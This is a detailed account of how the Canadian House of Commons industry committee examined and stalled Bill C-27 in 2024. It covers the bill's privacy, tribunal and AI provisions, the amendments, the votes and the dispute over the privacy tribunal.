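# The Canadian House of Commons industry committee and the stalling of Bill C-27 in 2024

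## What Bill C-27 contained and how the committee had to examine it

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, would have enacted three federal laws: a privacy law for companies, a law creating a tribunal to help enforce it, and Canada's first statute on artificial intelligence. François-Philippe Champagne, the Liberal minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced it in the House of Commons on June 16, 2022. The House later sent it to its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), which started voting on the text on April 8, 2024. INDU had not finished when prorogation formally ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, and the bill died.

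### The three Acts

The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced the privacy part of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which Parliament adopted in 2000. Companies would still have needed consent by default before collecting or using personal information, according to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022). But the bill added exceptions, including one for a company's "legitimate interest" where that interest outweighed any harm to the person. Individuals would have gained rights to have their data deleted and to receive an explanation when an automated system made a significant decision about them. Enforcement would have changed most. The federal Privacy Commissioner, who investigates complaints and makes non-binding recommendations under PIPEDA, could have issued orders.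 PIPEDA's maximum fine was $100,000. Under the CPPA, penalties could have reached $10 million or 3% of a company's gross global revenue, whichever was higher, and courts could have imposed larger fines for certain offences.

The power to impose those penalties would have gone to a new body, the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal. After an inquiry, the Commissioner could have recommended a penalty, and the tribunal would have decided whether to impose one and how large it should be. The cabinet would have appointed the tribunal's three to six members on the minister's recommendation, and at least three had to have experience in information and privacy law. The tribunal would also have heard appeals against the Commissioner's findings and orders, and could have substituted its own. Its decisions would have been final apart from judicial review, in which a court checks the legality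 of a decision without rehearing the case. The dispute that later stalled INDU was about whether the tribunal should exist.

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) covered AI systems in international and interprovincial trade. It did not apply to federal government institutions. Most of its duties fell on those who designed, developed or made available "high-impact" systems. They would have had to identify and reduce risks of harm and biased output, check that their measures worked, keep records, publish a plain-language description of the system and notify the minister if its use caused or was likely to cause material harm. The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill left the criteria for "high-impact" to regulations that the government would write after the Act had passed, so a company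 reading the bill in 2022 could not tell whether the main duties applied to it.

### The road to committee

Bill C-27 was the government's second attempt at privacy reform. Champagne's department had produced the first, Bill C-11, in November 2020. That bill contained earlier versions of the CPPA and the tribunal but no AI law, and it died when Parliament was dissolved in August 2021. Bill C-27 came up for second reading, the debate on a bill's general principle, on November 4, 2022. According to Michael Walsh of the law firm Gowling WLG, the opposition parties agreed with the principle but pressed for a thorough study in committee.

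The House referred Bill C-27 to the industry committee (INDU) on April 24, 2023, and INDU held its first hearing on the bill on September 26, according to the transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023). Nearly 22 months passed between the bill's introduction and the first clause-by-clause vote. About ten of those months went by before the referral, and another five before INDU heard a witness. Much of the Parliament's life had therefore passed before INDU's members did anything to the timetable in 2024.

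When the hearings opened on September 26, Champagne told INDU that he would support a series of amendments, but he did not bring their text. Brian Masse, the New Democrat on the committee, told The Hill Times that failing to produce the details before the study was "the worst thing they could have done" if the government wanted to move quickly. On September 28, just after Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne finished his opening remarks, opposition members interrupted the hearing and passed a motion demanding the amendments (Tech Newsday, *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills*, 2023).

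The demand had a practical basis. On October 17 Rick Perkins, a Conservative, argued at the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that members needed the amendments because witnesses were coming to say whether the bill's purpose clause did what it should. The government argued for holding back because drafting took time and the hearings ought to shape the text. Both points are reasonable, but the minister had created the problem by announcing changes before he could show them.

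### What the minister offered to change

Champagne answered in three letters. The first, dated October 3, outlined the intended changes to both Acts (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). On October 17 INDU asked for the full text of the privacy amendments and agreed to wait for the AI amendments until its hearings turned to AIDA. His department sent the privacy drafts on October 20 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). They would have described privacy as a "fundamental" right in the preamble and in the CPPA's purpose clause, and directed companies to take into account whether information concerned a minor.

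The drafts also included a concession on the tribunal. Some stakeholders and members of Parliament had objected that the tribunal could keep the Commissioner from correcting companies' conduct on his own. The drafts would have let the Commissioner sign a compliance agreement requiring a company to pay a specified sum, without going to the tribunal. If the company refused to sign, the Commissioner could still have recommended a penalty but not imposed one.

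The AI drafts reached INDU in the third letter, of November 28, in which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) supplied both the text and a long rationale. The central change was to the missing definition. A system would count as high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within a class listed in a schedule to the Act. There were seven classes:

- decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal
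- decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, at what cost and with what priority
- the use of biometric information to identify people without their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices that other law already covered
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
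- assistance to police and other peace officers

The cabinet could have added, altered or removed classes by regulation. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a redline by the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, shows the words "criteria" and "regulations" in the definition replaced by "class of uses" and "schedule".

The drafts also covered systems that the 2022 text had not singled out. A general-purpose system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, would have needed a risk assessment, tests of its safeguards and a third-party check of compliance before it first went on the market. Its maker would have had to use "best efforts" to ensure that the public could recognise its output as AI-generated. Any AI system that a person might mistake for a human would have had to identify itself as AI.

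For high-impact systems, the drafts replaced the single category of "person responsible" with separate duties for developing a machine-learning model, putting a system on the market and running it. They also moved the powers of investigation from the minister to an AI and Data Commissioner. Critics had pointed out that the minister would otherwise be policing an industry that his department was also supposed to promote. The change only partly addressed this conflict, because the Commissioner would have stayed inside the department and the minister would have kept the power to order remedies.

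On the day of that letter, a witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that AIDA was "fundamentally flawed", with no definition of a high-impact system and, even after a letter from the minister, no criteria for one. The text dated November 28 did supply a definition and some criteria. Before changing the list, the cabinet would have had to consider how severe and widespread the possible harms were, including harms to human rights, and whether other laws already dealt with them. Much of the detail still depended on future regulations. The size of the rewrite was also a problem, because INDU would be voting on an AI law substantially different from the one the House had approved in principle in April 2023. One draft motion replaced nearly all of the text from page 88 to page 90 of the bill, where AIDA's core duties began.

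### How clause-by-clause consideration works

After the hearings, a committee goes through a bill clause by clause, debating and voting on each clause and every amendment moved to it. It leaves the short title and the preamble until the end, because their wording may have to reflect changes to the rest of the bill. On April 8, 2024, INDU postponed clause 1 and the preamble under Standing Order 75(1), one of the House's permanent rules, and the chair then called clause 2 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Minutes of Proceedings*, 2024).

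Within a clause, members take amendments in the order of the lines they would change. While an amendment is being debated, another member may propose a subamendment, which is a change to the amendment itself. The committee must dispose of the subamendment before returning to the amendment, which is altered if the subamendment passed. Further subamendments can follow, one at a time. The committee votes on the clause only when no amendments are left, then goes on to the next clause. It can set a clause aside and come back to it only if it agrees to do so.

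In most bills a clause is a paragraph or a page. Bill C-27 had only 40 clauses, and three of them each contained an entire Act of Parliament. The numbering in House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), read together with the Library of Parliament's summary, gives this layout:

| Part of the bill | Clauses | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Preamble and 1 | Aims of the bill; short title |
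| Part 1 | 2 | The whole CPPA, 130 sections |
| Part 1 | 3 to 36 | Changes to other laws; transitional rules |
| Part 2 | 37 and 38 | The Act creating the tribunal; a related amendment |
| Part 3 | 39 | The whole of AIDA |
| Part 4 | 40 | Coming into force |

AIDA was in the third of the bill's four parts, followed only by the coming-into-force clause. The first amendment INDU voted on concerned line 3 of page 3, and AIDA began on page 85. To reach it in the usual order, members had to deal with every amendment to the CPPA, vote on clause 2, and then work through 36 more clauses. Champagne had described his AI amendments as "substantial and interlinked" and asked INDU to review them as a whole, but they were all to clause 39 or to a new schedule attached to it.

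The bill's layout also meant that the committee had to deal with the tribunal early. Clause 37 would have set it up, but its powers to penalise companies and hear appeals were in the CPPA, inside clause 2. Anyone who wanted to remove the tribunal had to start with clause 2, as the Conservatives did with amendment CPC-9. A disagreement about who should fine companies for privacy violations could therefore delay the bill's AI law, which had almost nothing to do with that question.

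On April 8, INDU adopted a steering committee report that scheduled work on a different bill to start on June 3. If members meant to finish C-27 first, they had eight weeks, and the report reserved some meetings for other subjects.

### The votes

The governing Liberals had no majority in the House or on INDU. The committee's chair, Joël Lightbound, was a Liberal and could vote only to break a tie, which left eleven voting members. Two recorded votes in the minutes of April 8 show how the committee divided once each member's party is added, since the minutes list only names.

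The four Conservatives who voted that day were Perkins, Brad Vis, Ryan Williams and Bernard Généreux. Perkins was a vice-chair and led for his party on the bill. The five Liberals were Ryan Turnbull, Viviane Lapointe, Jennifer O'Connell, Francesco Sorbara and Tony Van Bynen. Turnbull, Champagne's parliamentary secretary, moved the government's first amendment. Jean-Denis Garon voted for the Bloc Québécois, which runs only in Quebec, and Masse for the New Democrats.

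The first vote was on a motion by Vis to hold four immediate meetings on Canada's weak productivity. Garon and Masse joined the Liberals to defeat it 7 to 4. The second vote was on Turnbull's amendment. Masse sided with the Conservatives, but Garon voted with the government, which was enough to pass the amendment 6 to 5.

With all eleven voting members present, the government needed one opposition vote to carry anything, and the Conservatives needed both Garon and Masse to defeat it. Lightbound would vote only to break a tie, which could happen only if someone was absent or abstained.

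A majority on the committee could decide an amendment only after debate on it ended. Under the House's rules, a committee chair may not end a debate while members present still wish to speak, unless the committee or the House has set a time limit. Any party that expected to lose a vote on an amendment, including the governing party, could therefore delay the vote by continuing to talk.

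## The first amendments to the privacy part, April to June 2024

The work plan that INDU adopted on April 8 set aside most of April and May for clause-by-clause consideration. It reserved one meeting in May for the government's spending estimates and added two meetings for other studies. Bill C-352, on competition law, was due to follow on June 3. All parties accepted the plan, but minutes later Brad Vis moved his unsuccessful motion for four meetings on productivity.

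Ryan Turnbull asked whether the motion was meant to delay Bill C-27. Jean-Denis Garon told the committee he was sure it was. Rick Perkins replied that the four meetings would be in addition to those for the bill, and that the Bank of Canada had warned about productivity only after the steering committee met. The exchange took about 15 minutes.

### Fifty minutes on a numeral

INDU labels each amendment with the party that submitted it and a number. G-1, the government's first, changed the words "the schedule" at the start of the CPPA to "Schedule 1". Officials said the Department of Justice had recommended the change for precision and that it did not alter policy.

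Perkins asked why a law with a single schedule needed to number it. He then connected the number to the government's planned schedule for AIDA, a list of high-impact uses that included content moderation on online platforms. He believed this entry would let the government influence what Canadians saw online. The officials answered that the two schedules belonged to separate Acts and were unrelated. Lightbound, as chair, told Perkins to keep to G-1, since members would vote on the AI schedule when they reached it.

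Ryan Williams, another Conservative, suggested setting G-1 aside. Lightbound said this would mean setting aside all of clause 2 and its 156 amendments. G-1 carried by a single vote about 50 minutes after Lightbound called the clause. He told members, "Congratulations. That's the first of 156 amendments on clause 2," according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*, a republished transcript.

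### A preamble for the CPPA

Vis then moved a substantive amendment, CPC-1. Bill C-27's preamble mentioned privacy as a fundamental right, but it was outside the three Acts. The Privacy Commissioner had warned that once Parliament passed the bill, neither the CPPA nor AIDA would contain those words. CPC-1 would put a preamble inside the CPPA, where courts could use it to interpret the law. The new preamble described privacy as a fundamental right and added that the handling of personal information should "respect minors' privacy and their best interests".

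On April 10 Turnbull proposed a subamendment to replace "best interests" with a statement that minors' information was "worthy of stronger protection". Mark Schaan, a senior official in François-Philippe Champagne's department, defended the change before the industry committee. He said that courts understood the "best interests of the child" in custody disputes, but that businesses, most of them small, would not know what the phrase required when they handled data.

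Vis and Perkins's replies took up most of the meeting's first hour. They cited the United Nations convention on children's rights, a California law and a joint declaration by Canada's privacy commissioners, from which Perkins read at length. Vis also said that Commissioner Philippe Dufresne had told him the day before that the government's wording would make it harder to protect children. Garon made the legal argument more briefly, saying that Parliament often passes laws containing concepts that courts must interpret and could hardly stop legislating for that reason.

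The opposition's arguments changed the government's position, and Turnbull restored the Conservative wording on minors with unanimous consent. The rest of his subamendment removed the preamble's references to AI, which the CPPA did not regulate. INDU adopted it and then CPC-1 without a recorded vote. Settling the preamble had taken about two hours over two meetings.

### "Generally accepted best practices"

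Brian Masse's amendment NDP-2 proposed deleting the phrase "in accordance with generally accepted best practices" from the bill's definition of "anonymize". The definition also required companies to alter the information irreversibly so that no one could be identified from it by any means. The CPPA would not have applied to anonymized information, so a loose definition would have let companies take data outside the law.

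He was following the Privacy Commissioner, who had objected that the bill did not explain what those practices were and that some organizations might rely on techniques too weak for their data. Masse added that industry would have a large part in writing the standards and could then use them against the Commissioner. Schaan told the committee on April 15 that the phrase required companies to keep up with advances in technology, and that Quebec's privacy law also contained it. One member asked why Schaan's department accepted an undefined concept here after rejecting "best interests" as too uncertain for business. The department had a partial answer, since the definition of "anonymize" at least stated the result a company had to achieve.

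Lightbound suspended the sitting after about an hour and 45 minutes of debate over two meetings. Masse objected to negotiating out of public view. Twelve minutes later, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #118 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Turnbull announced that the parties had agreed to remove the phrase and add language on "reasonably foreseeable risk", with the exact wording to follow.

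*INDU committee takes out “accepted practices” language from C-27* (2024), in the trade publication The Wire Report, dated the removal to that day. But the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) did not vote until April 17, when it adopted Turnbull's subamendment and then NDP-2. The new test required that there be "no reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances" of identifying someone. Quebec's law contained a similar test, so the compromise replaced one part of Quebec's approach with another. It was also less strict on companies than Masse's original text, which would have allowed no possibility of identification.

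INDU worked quickly for the rest of that evening, voting 11 to 0 to correct the French definition of "de-identify". Perkins withdrew his definition of "lawful authority", the legal basis on which public bodies act, and Turnbull's replacement definition passed 11 to 0. On April 29 members voted 10 to 1 to define a minor as anyone under 18, and agreed unanimously that personal information included information that a company had inferred about someone. They also adopted a definition of "profiling", the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

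### Twenty-three days to define "sensitive"

Vis moved the next definition, CPC-7, on April 29. The bill treated minors' information as sensitive but did not define the word more generally, although the CPPA tied the strength of a company's safeguards to the sensitivity of the data. His text covered "any information pertaining to an individual that reveals" something on a list of nine:

- racial or ethnic origin
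- political opinions, beliefs, memberships and donations
- sexual orientation or habits
- genetic or biometric data that could identify the person
- health, including treatment and prescriptions
- government identifiers such as passport numbers
- the contents of electronic devices
- passwords
- financial data

Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, sitting in for Garon, wanted a general category at the end. He first proposed any other information "violating the fundamental right to privacy", then withdrew this and proposed information in which a person had a high reasonable expectation of privacy because of how it was used or disclosed. Lightbound ended work on the bill for the day with ten minutes left in the meeting and the new wording still to be circulated.

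The next meeting, on May 1, lasted 43 minutes. At the start, Garon, who was back, could not find his colleague's subamendment, and Lightbound was unsure whether members had received it in writing. The transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology shows that Garon started from the version Savard-Tremblay had already withdrawn. On May 6, members spent nearly two hours on the definition. Garon replaced the subamendment with one of his own, but members did not vote on it. The Wire Report's headline, *INDU committee stuck on amendments to 'sensitive data' in Digital Charter Act*, was accurate.

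The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology voted on the definition of sensitive information on May 22. Garon's subamendment moved the expectation of privacy from the end of the definition to the beginning. Information would be sensitive if the person "generally has a high expectation of privacy" in it, and the list would supply examples. The subamendment also removed the contents of electronic devices from the list. The committee agreed to it and then to a subamendment from Perkins. His three substantive changes were to replace "includes" with "may include", correct "social security" to the Canadian term "social insurance", and add data revealing a person's location. The committee passed the amended definition 11 to 0.

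The May version differed from Vis's April text in more than its list, which still had nine entries. The April text made a prescription record sensitive by listing it. The May list gave only things that sensitive information "may include", so a company could argue that a listed item did not qualify. But the general test could also cover unlisted information.

INDU took 23 days to settle the definition, though no member opposed the result. The meetings of May 1 and May 6 used two hours and 41 minutes without a vote on the definition, which also took up parts of the April 29 and May 22 meetings. Conservative and Bloc members moved the amendment and every subamendment to it, so the government's amendments did not cause this delay.

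Perkins's next amendment immediately passed 11 to 0. It defined "significant impact", a term that helped determine when a company had to explain an automated decision, as "an impact that meets the prescribed criteria". "Prescribed" meant that the government would set the criteria later by regulation, as the original AIDA had done with the definition of "high-impact". Williams then moved CPC-9, the proposal to remove the tribunal.

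### The pace, and who was to blame for it

The sequence below comes from the minutes and transcripts. For each meeting, the last column shows where in the bill the amendment being debated when the meeting ended would have gone.

| Meeting | Adopted | Under debate at the end | Page and line |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | G-1 | CPC-1, preamble | 3, after 7 |
| April 10 | CPC-1 | NDP-2, "anonymize" | 3, 16–17 |
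| April 15 | None | NDP-2, put off to next meeting | 3, 16–17 |
| April 17 | NDP-2; "de-identify" (French); "lawful authority" | "Minor" | 5, after 25 |
| April 29 | "Minor"; "inferred information"; "profiling" | CPC-7, "sensitive" | 5, after 33 |
| May 1 | None | CPC-7 | 5, after 33 |
| May 6 | None | CPC-7 | 5, after 33 |
| May 22 | CPC-7; "significant impact" | CPC-9, tribunal | 5, from 39 |

In just over six weeks, INDU had adopted ten amendments and advanced from page 3 to page 5 of the bill, still on the CPPA's definitions. AIDA began 80 pages later. At that rate, the remaining amendments to clause 2 would have needed around a hundred more meetings. That estimate is somewhat high, because adopting one amendment can eliminate others, as NDP-2 eliminated the government's G-2.

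Slow debate and limited meeting time were both part of the reason. The committee spent roughly 14 hours on the bill over the eight meetings, and the calendar in openparliament.ca's *Industry, Science and Technology Committee in 2024* shows no meetings between April 17 and April 29 or between May 8 and May 22.

Opposition members blamed the state of the bill. Masse said on the first day that it was "much smaller than the amendments in front of me to fix the bill". Bernard Généreux complained on April 10 that members had 250 amendments to consider and that the Liberals had submitted more than 50 of them to their own legislation. Perkins, according to openparliament.ca, counted 55 government amendments and complained that none of them put the right to privacy in a preamble to the CPPA. By these counts, the other parties had submitted more than three-quarters of the total. Turnbull moved only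 two of the ten amendments that INDU adopted by May 22. The government's late rewriting lengthened the work, but it does not explain why the first ten amendments took six weeks.

The Liberals blamed Conservative speeches for the slow progress. During the debate on G-1, Jennifer O'Connell accused the Conservatives of a filibuster over whether to write "Schedule" or "Schedule 1", as openparliament.ca records. She had good grounds, since Perkins was using a numbering change to argue about an AI provision that INDU would not reach for months. The accusation fits the later meetings less well. The long speeches of April 10 led Turnbull to change his text, and on April 17 and 29 the same members adopted six amendments in under four hours. Three Conservative motions on other subjects took only about 40 minutes in total: Vis's on productivity, one from Perkins on April 15 for an official's speaking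 notes on AI, and one from Williams on April 29 about subsidies for electric-vehicle batteries.

### Other business that spring

The work plan took more time from the bill than those motions did. Its first item was ELYSIS, a low-carbon smelting technology from the aluminium producers Rio Tinto and Alcoa. Rio Tinto's aluminium chief testified for an hour on April 17, but INDU sat until 8:18 p.m. that day and still spent almost two hours on Bill C-27. For May 8, however, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Notice of meeting* (2024) listed Champagne for two hours and his officials for three, with no clause-by-clause work. Lightbound had told members that they needed to hear from the minister before the end of May about both Rio Tinto and the spending estimates.

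The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology also planned one extra meeting in May on Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), a federally funded foundation facing allegations of conflicts of interest. SDTC came up again on May 27, during a meeting on Bill C-27, when Perkins moved to summon witnesses including Navdeep Bains, Champagne's predecessor as minister. Turnbull tried to end the debate but failed. Garon and Masse voted with the Conservatives to pass the motion 6 to 5, and the committee returned to the bill the same morning.

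Bill C-352 occupied four of the five meetings in June. Jagmeet Singh, the leader of the New Democrats, had proposed it to strengthen competition law, but Parliament had since taken up many of the same changes in other bills. On June 17, INDU went through it clause by clause in a single meeting and agreed to send it back to the House. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Nineteenth Report* (2024) shows that members deleted the title and clauses 2 to 13. In April, every party had accepted the June 3 start date, so no single party was responsible for the time that Bill C-27 lost to Bill C-352.

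At the same meeting, Williams moved that the committee hold five more meetings over the summer. His motion listed competition, wireless prices and SDTC's funding as subjects but did not mention Bill C-27. He told the committee that his party still wanted to finish the bill in the fall. Turnbull moved to adjourn the debate, and members agreed 9 to 1.

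## The deadlock over the privacy tribunal, May to September 2024

On May 22, Conservative MP Ryan Williams moved CPC-9, an amendment that would have given the power to fine companies to the Privacy Commissioner instead of the planned tribunal. The committee debated it at three meetings before the summer without voting on it. On September 26, the amendment and a Conservative subamendment were still pending.

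### What CPC-9 would have changed

CPC-9 contained thirteen changes to clause 2, all listed in the minutes of May 22 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *INDU Committee Meeting*, 2024). The first would have deleted the definition of the tribunal. The next five would have let the Commissioner impose penalties himself, by an order like his other orders, after hearing the company's representations and concluding that a penalty was appropriate. He, rather than the tribunal, would have weighed the bill's listed factors when setting the amount.

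Another change replaced the sections on appeals to the tribunal with one on judicial review. The Commissioner would have defended his decisions in court, and the court could not have made him pay the other side's costs. Most of the remaining changes removed stray references to the tribunal, but one deleted 15 lines on page 51 that gave individuals a right to sue companies for damages.

CPC-9 did not amend clause 37, which would have created the tribunal. Samir Chhabra, a director general in François-Philippe Champagne's department, warned that Part 2 of the bill would need changes too. Williams replied that this was the whole point, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #124 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

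### One complaint under each system

Suppose that a fitness app sells its users' location histories to an advertiser without asking them, and one user complains to the Commissioner.

Under the bill as drafted, a user could complain to the Commissioner for free. The Commissioner could try mediation or negotiate a compliance agreement with the company. If those failed, he could hold an inquiry, find a violation and order the company to stop. He could only recommend a fine, and the tribunal would decide whether to impose it and how large to make it. The company could also appeal the Commissioner's finding and order to the tribunal, which would have to accept his view of the facts unless he had made a clear error. The company could then ask the Federal Court for judicial review of the tribunal's decision but could not appeal it. Once the finding was final, the user could sue for damages.

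CPC-9 would leave the process unchanged until the Commissioner found a violation. He would then hear the company's arguments about a penalty and set the fine himself. The company could not appeal to a tribunal and would go directly to court for judicial review. But the user would lose the right to sue based on the Commissioner's finding.

### The subamendment on lawsuits

Rick Perkins told INDU on May 27 that the Conservatives had mistakenly deleted the right to sue while removing references to the tribunal. His subamendment restored the section's opening words, so that a person harmed by a violation could sue for the loss. It left out the bill's conditions that the Commissioner or the tribunal first had to find that the company had broken the law.

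Mark Schaan, the senior official, objected that this went well beyond restoring the original right. Anyone who believed a company had violated the Act could sue without a finding, and he expected lawyers to recruit clients for class actions. Courts and the Commissioner might also read the same law differently. Perkins replied that someone who did not want to wait, say, two years for the Commissioner could go directly to court.

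Ryan Turnbull questioned Schaan for about half an hour, mostly on the cost, delay and confusion that the subamendment might cause. Jean-Denis Garon then asked whether a person could still choose to wait for the Commissioner's report and use it in court. Schaan said yes, according to the transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. His answer showed that the change would not necessarily raise costs for victims, but it did not resolve the concern about conflicting interpretations.

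Brian Masse planned to fix this once INDU had dealt with Perkins's text, by moving to restore the condition that the Commissioner must first find a violation, but without the tribunal. On May 29 Williams said he thought everyone agreed that complaints should start with the Commissioner. The parties were therefore close on the subamendment, but members did not vote on Perkins's version, so Masse could not move his.

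### Would the tribunal have slowed cases down?

Williams's main objection was that the tribunal would add cost and delay. He cited Commissioner Philippe Dufresne, who had told INDU that another level of review "will add a delay and a cost" and had called the tribunal a fourth layer in the complaints process.

The officials argued the tribunal would save time. Chhabra said a privacy case took about two years on average to reach the Federal Court, and appeals could follow in two higher courts. His colleague Runa Angus, a senior director, pointed to the federal Social Security Tribunal, which had heard cases in 43 days in 2021–22. The officials also stressed that the privacy tribunal would defer to the Commissioner's findings, whereas a court would consider the case from the beginning.

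Much of this compared the tribunal with the existing law rather than with CPC-9. Under that law, courts hear cases anew because the Commissioner can only make recommendations. CPC-9 would have let him make binding decisions, subject to judicial review, which Angus herself had described as a check on whether a decision was reasonable. Yet Chhabra told Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal, on May 29 that without the tribunal each level of court would hear the case anew. Under the text Williams had moved, the fitness company would have had one fewer body to go through.

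Comparisons with other tribunals did not settle much either. The Social Security Tribunal rules on benefit claims, which are a poor guide to a contested fine of several million dollars. Williams preferred to compare the proposed privacy tribunal with the Competition Tribunal, which he said took well over a year on average to decide a case. Chhabra answered that the Competition Tribunal, unlike the proposed one, owed no deference to the investigators whose cases it heard.

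The Conservatives also argued that the tribunal would give companies less reason to settle. Perkins read out a submission that Daniel Therrien, then Privacy Commissioner, had made on Bill C-11, the government's previous privacy bill. Therrien had warned that the tribunal would encourage companies to appeal when they might otherwise have sought common ground with his office. Chhabra told the committee that this misunderstood the bill, since any competent lawyer would rather have a court hear the case afresh than go to a tribunal that deferred to the Commissioner. His answer again assumed that the court would do so.

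### What Dufresne and Denham had said

Both sides claimed the support of the current Commissioner, Dufresne. Williams listed him among the tribunal's opponents, while Chhabra said that removing it would be inconsistent with his recommendations. According to Angus, Dufresne had published 15 priority changes to the CPPA, and removing the tribunal was not among them (openparliament.ca). Angus said Dufresne had asked for challenges to the tribunal's decisions to go straight to the Federal Court of Appeal, and for more freedom to negotiate compliance agreements. The government, Angus said, had rejected the first request and drafted amendments to meet the second.

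Williams understood these requests as a fallback in case Parliament kept the tribunal. He may have been right, because Dufresne had introduced them as "two options to solve" the problem of delay and cost. But the Conservatives tended to blur the difference between disliking an extra layer of review and asking for CPC-9.

Both sides cited Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner of the United Kingdom, in support of their position. Angus named her first among six witnesses who supported the tribunal. Williams had already counted her among its opponents, and he read out her testimony that it would limit the Commissioner's independence and power to make orders. Chhabra did not dispute the quotation. According to openparliament.ca, his notes also recorded her saying that tribunals become expert over time and that the bill aimed at administrative fairness. Her evidence seems to have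 included both criticism and defence of the tribunal.

### Separating investigation from punishment

The officials' stronger argument was about fairness. CPC-9 would have let one office choose its targets, investigate them, find them at fault and impose multimillion-dollar fines. Chhabra said Canadians did not expect a "single judge, jury and executioner". He warned that companies could challenge this system under the constitutional guarantee of an impartial hearing and that, if they won, the Commissioner might lose all his new powers. CPC-9 would have let companies make representations, but it did not separate the investigators from the decision-makers.

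Williams replied that privacy regulators elsewhere imposed fines directly and that no other G7 country had a tribunal like the proposed one. Chhabra said that Australia, New Zealand, Ireland, Singapore, France and the United Kingdom all separated investigation from penalties in some way. Of these, only France and the United Kingdom belong to the G7, but the examples did counter the broader claim that Canada would be an outlier in separating the two functions.

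Brad Vis asked whether many other countries kept oversight and adjudication inside one body, and Chhabra acknowledged that some did, so the international comparison did not show that Canada needed a second institution. Quebec's privacy regulator has a separate division for each function. Chhabra thought a similar separation inside the federal Commissioner's office would be very difficult, partly because the office also enforces the Privacy Act, which governs the federal government's own use of personal data. This practical difficulty did not rule out a divided office as a compromise, but neither CPC-9 nor the bill included one.

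The officials also used the Commissioner's record in court to argue for a check on his powers. On May 22 they said that about 50 cases had gone to court since 2003 and that judges had disagreed with the Commissioner in 70% of them. On May 29 Chhabra put the number of cases at about 46. He added that the Commissioner had been a primary appellant in only a minority of them and that the 70% loss rate applied to that minority, which implies far fewer defeats. Williams, by contrast, had cited the Commissioner's office as saying that courts had taken issue with only one of its rulings in 40 years.

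Two smaller disputes concerned independence. Williams feared that the minister would fill the tribunal with patronage appointees. Chhabra noted that the cabinet would make the appointments, but this did not reassure Vis, because up to half the members could have no background in privacy. Diane McLeod, Alberta's privacy commissioner, had worried that appeals to the tribunal could interfere with joint federal-provincial investigations. The officials answered that the CPPA expressly allowed the federal Commissioner to make agreements with the provinces and that the tribunal would not take part in investigations.

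### Six votes against the tribunal

Masse told INDU on May 29 that the tribunal had some benefits, but that he had not heard a good enough case for it and would rather give any extra resources to the Commissioner. He said he would support the amendment to abandon the tribunal.

Garon took longer to state a position. On September 26 he called CPC-9 a good amendment and said there was "a way forward without the tribunal", although he understood why the Liberals did not want to give the Commissioner every power. He also said that the minister or his department had given Turnbull an almost impossible task, since all three opposition parties disagreed with the tribunal. He stopped short of promising to vote for CPC-9. But if he joined Masse and the four Conservatives, the tribunal's opponents would win six to five, and the government would lose a central part of its enforcement system.

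The Liberals had a clear reason to put off a vote, and some of what they said and did in May fits it. At the end of his questions on May 27, Turnbull said of Perkins's subamendment, "we can't have this subamendment go forward. I won't let it." Two days later, after Masse had announced his position, Turnbull, Van Bynen, Vance Badawey and Chandra Arya questioned the officials for nearly all of the remaining hour and a half. Perkins was the only opposition member to take a turn, for a few minutes. Many of the questions were about points the officials had already covered. Badawey, who was new to the committee, said, "I do want to be repetitive, and I do not apologize for that." Joël Lightbound then ended the meeting, which was the last on the bill before the summer.

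### The filibuster dispute of September 26

On September 25 Champagne told reporters in Montreal that he deplored the conduct of the opposition parties, and that for over a year they had "done everything possible to slow the legislative process". The quotation is from a La Presse newspaper article that Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative who had joined INDU that month, translated aloud for her colleagues.

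Perkins responded the next morning with a motion of censure. In it, he accused Champagne of leaving the bill untouched for a year before second reading, and Liberal members of filibustering at five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings. The first charge was exaggerated, since second reading had begun within five months of the bill's introduction. The motion would have recorded INDU's disagreement with the minister and sent him a letter asking him to have the Liberal members stop filibustering.

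Perkins's total of ten meetings was correct for the period from April 8 to May 29. He said that the Liberals had spent the last five of them filibustering a single amendment, but the minutes and transcripts of those five meetings give a different picture:

| Meeting | Amendment | What took up the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | CPC-7, "sensitive" | A Bloc subamendment |
| May 6 | CPC-7 | Another Bloc subamendment |
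| May 22 | CPC-7, then CPC-9 | Williams's case and questions from several parties |
| May 27 | CPC-9 | A Conservative motion on SDTC; the subamendment |
| May 29 | CPC-9 | Mostly Liberal questions to officials |

INDU debated CPC-9 at three meetings, for just under five hours in total. Perkins had been more accurate on May 29, when he complained of six meetings on two items. That count matches the record if the two items are CPC-7 and CPC-9, although Conservative and Bloc proposals had caused the delay over CPC-7.

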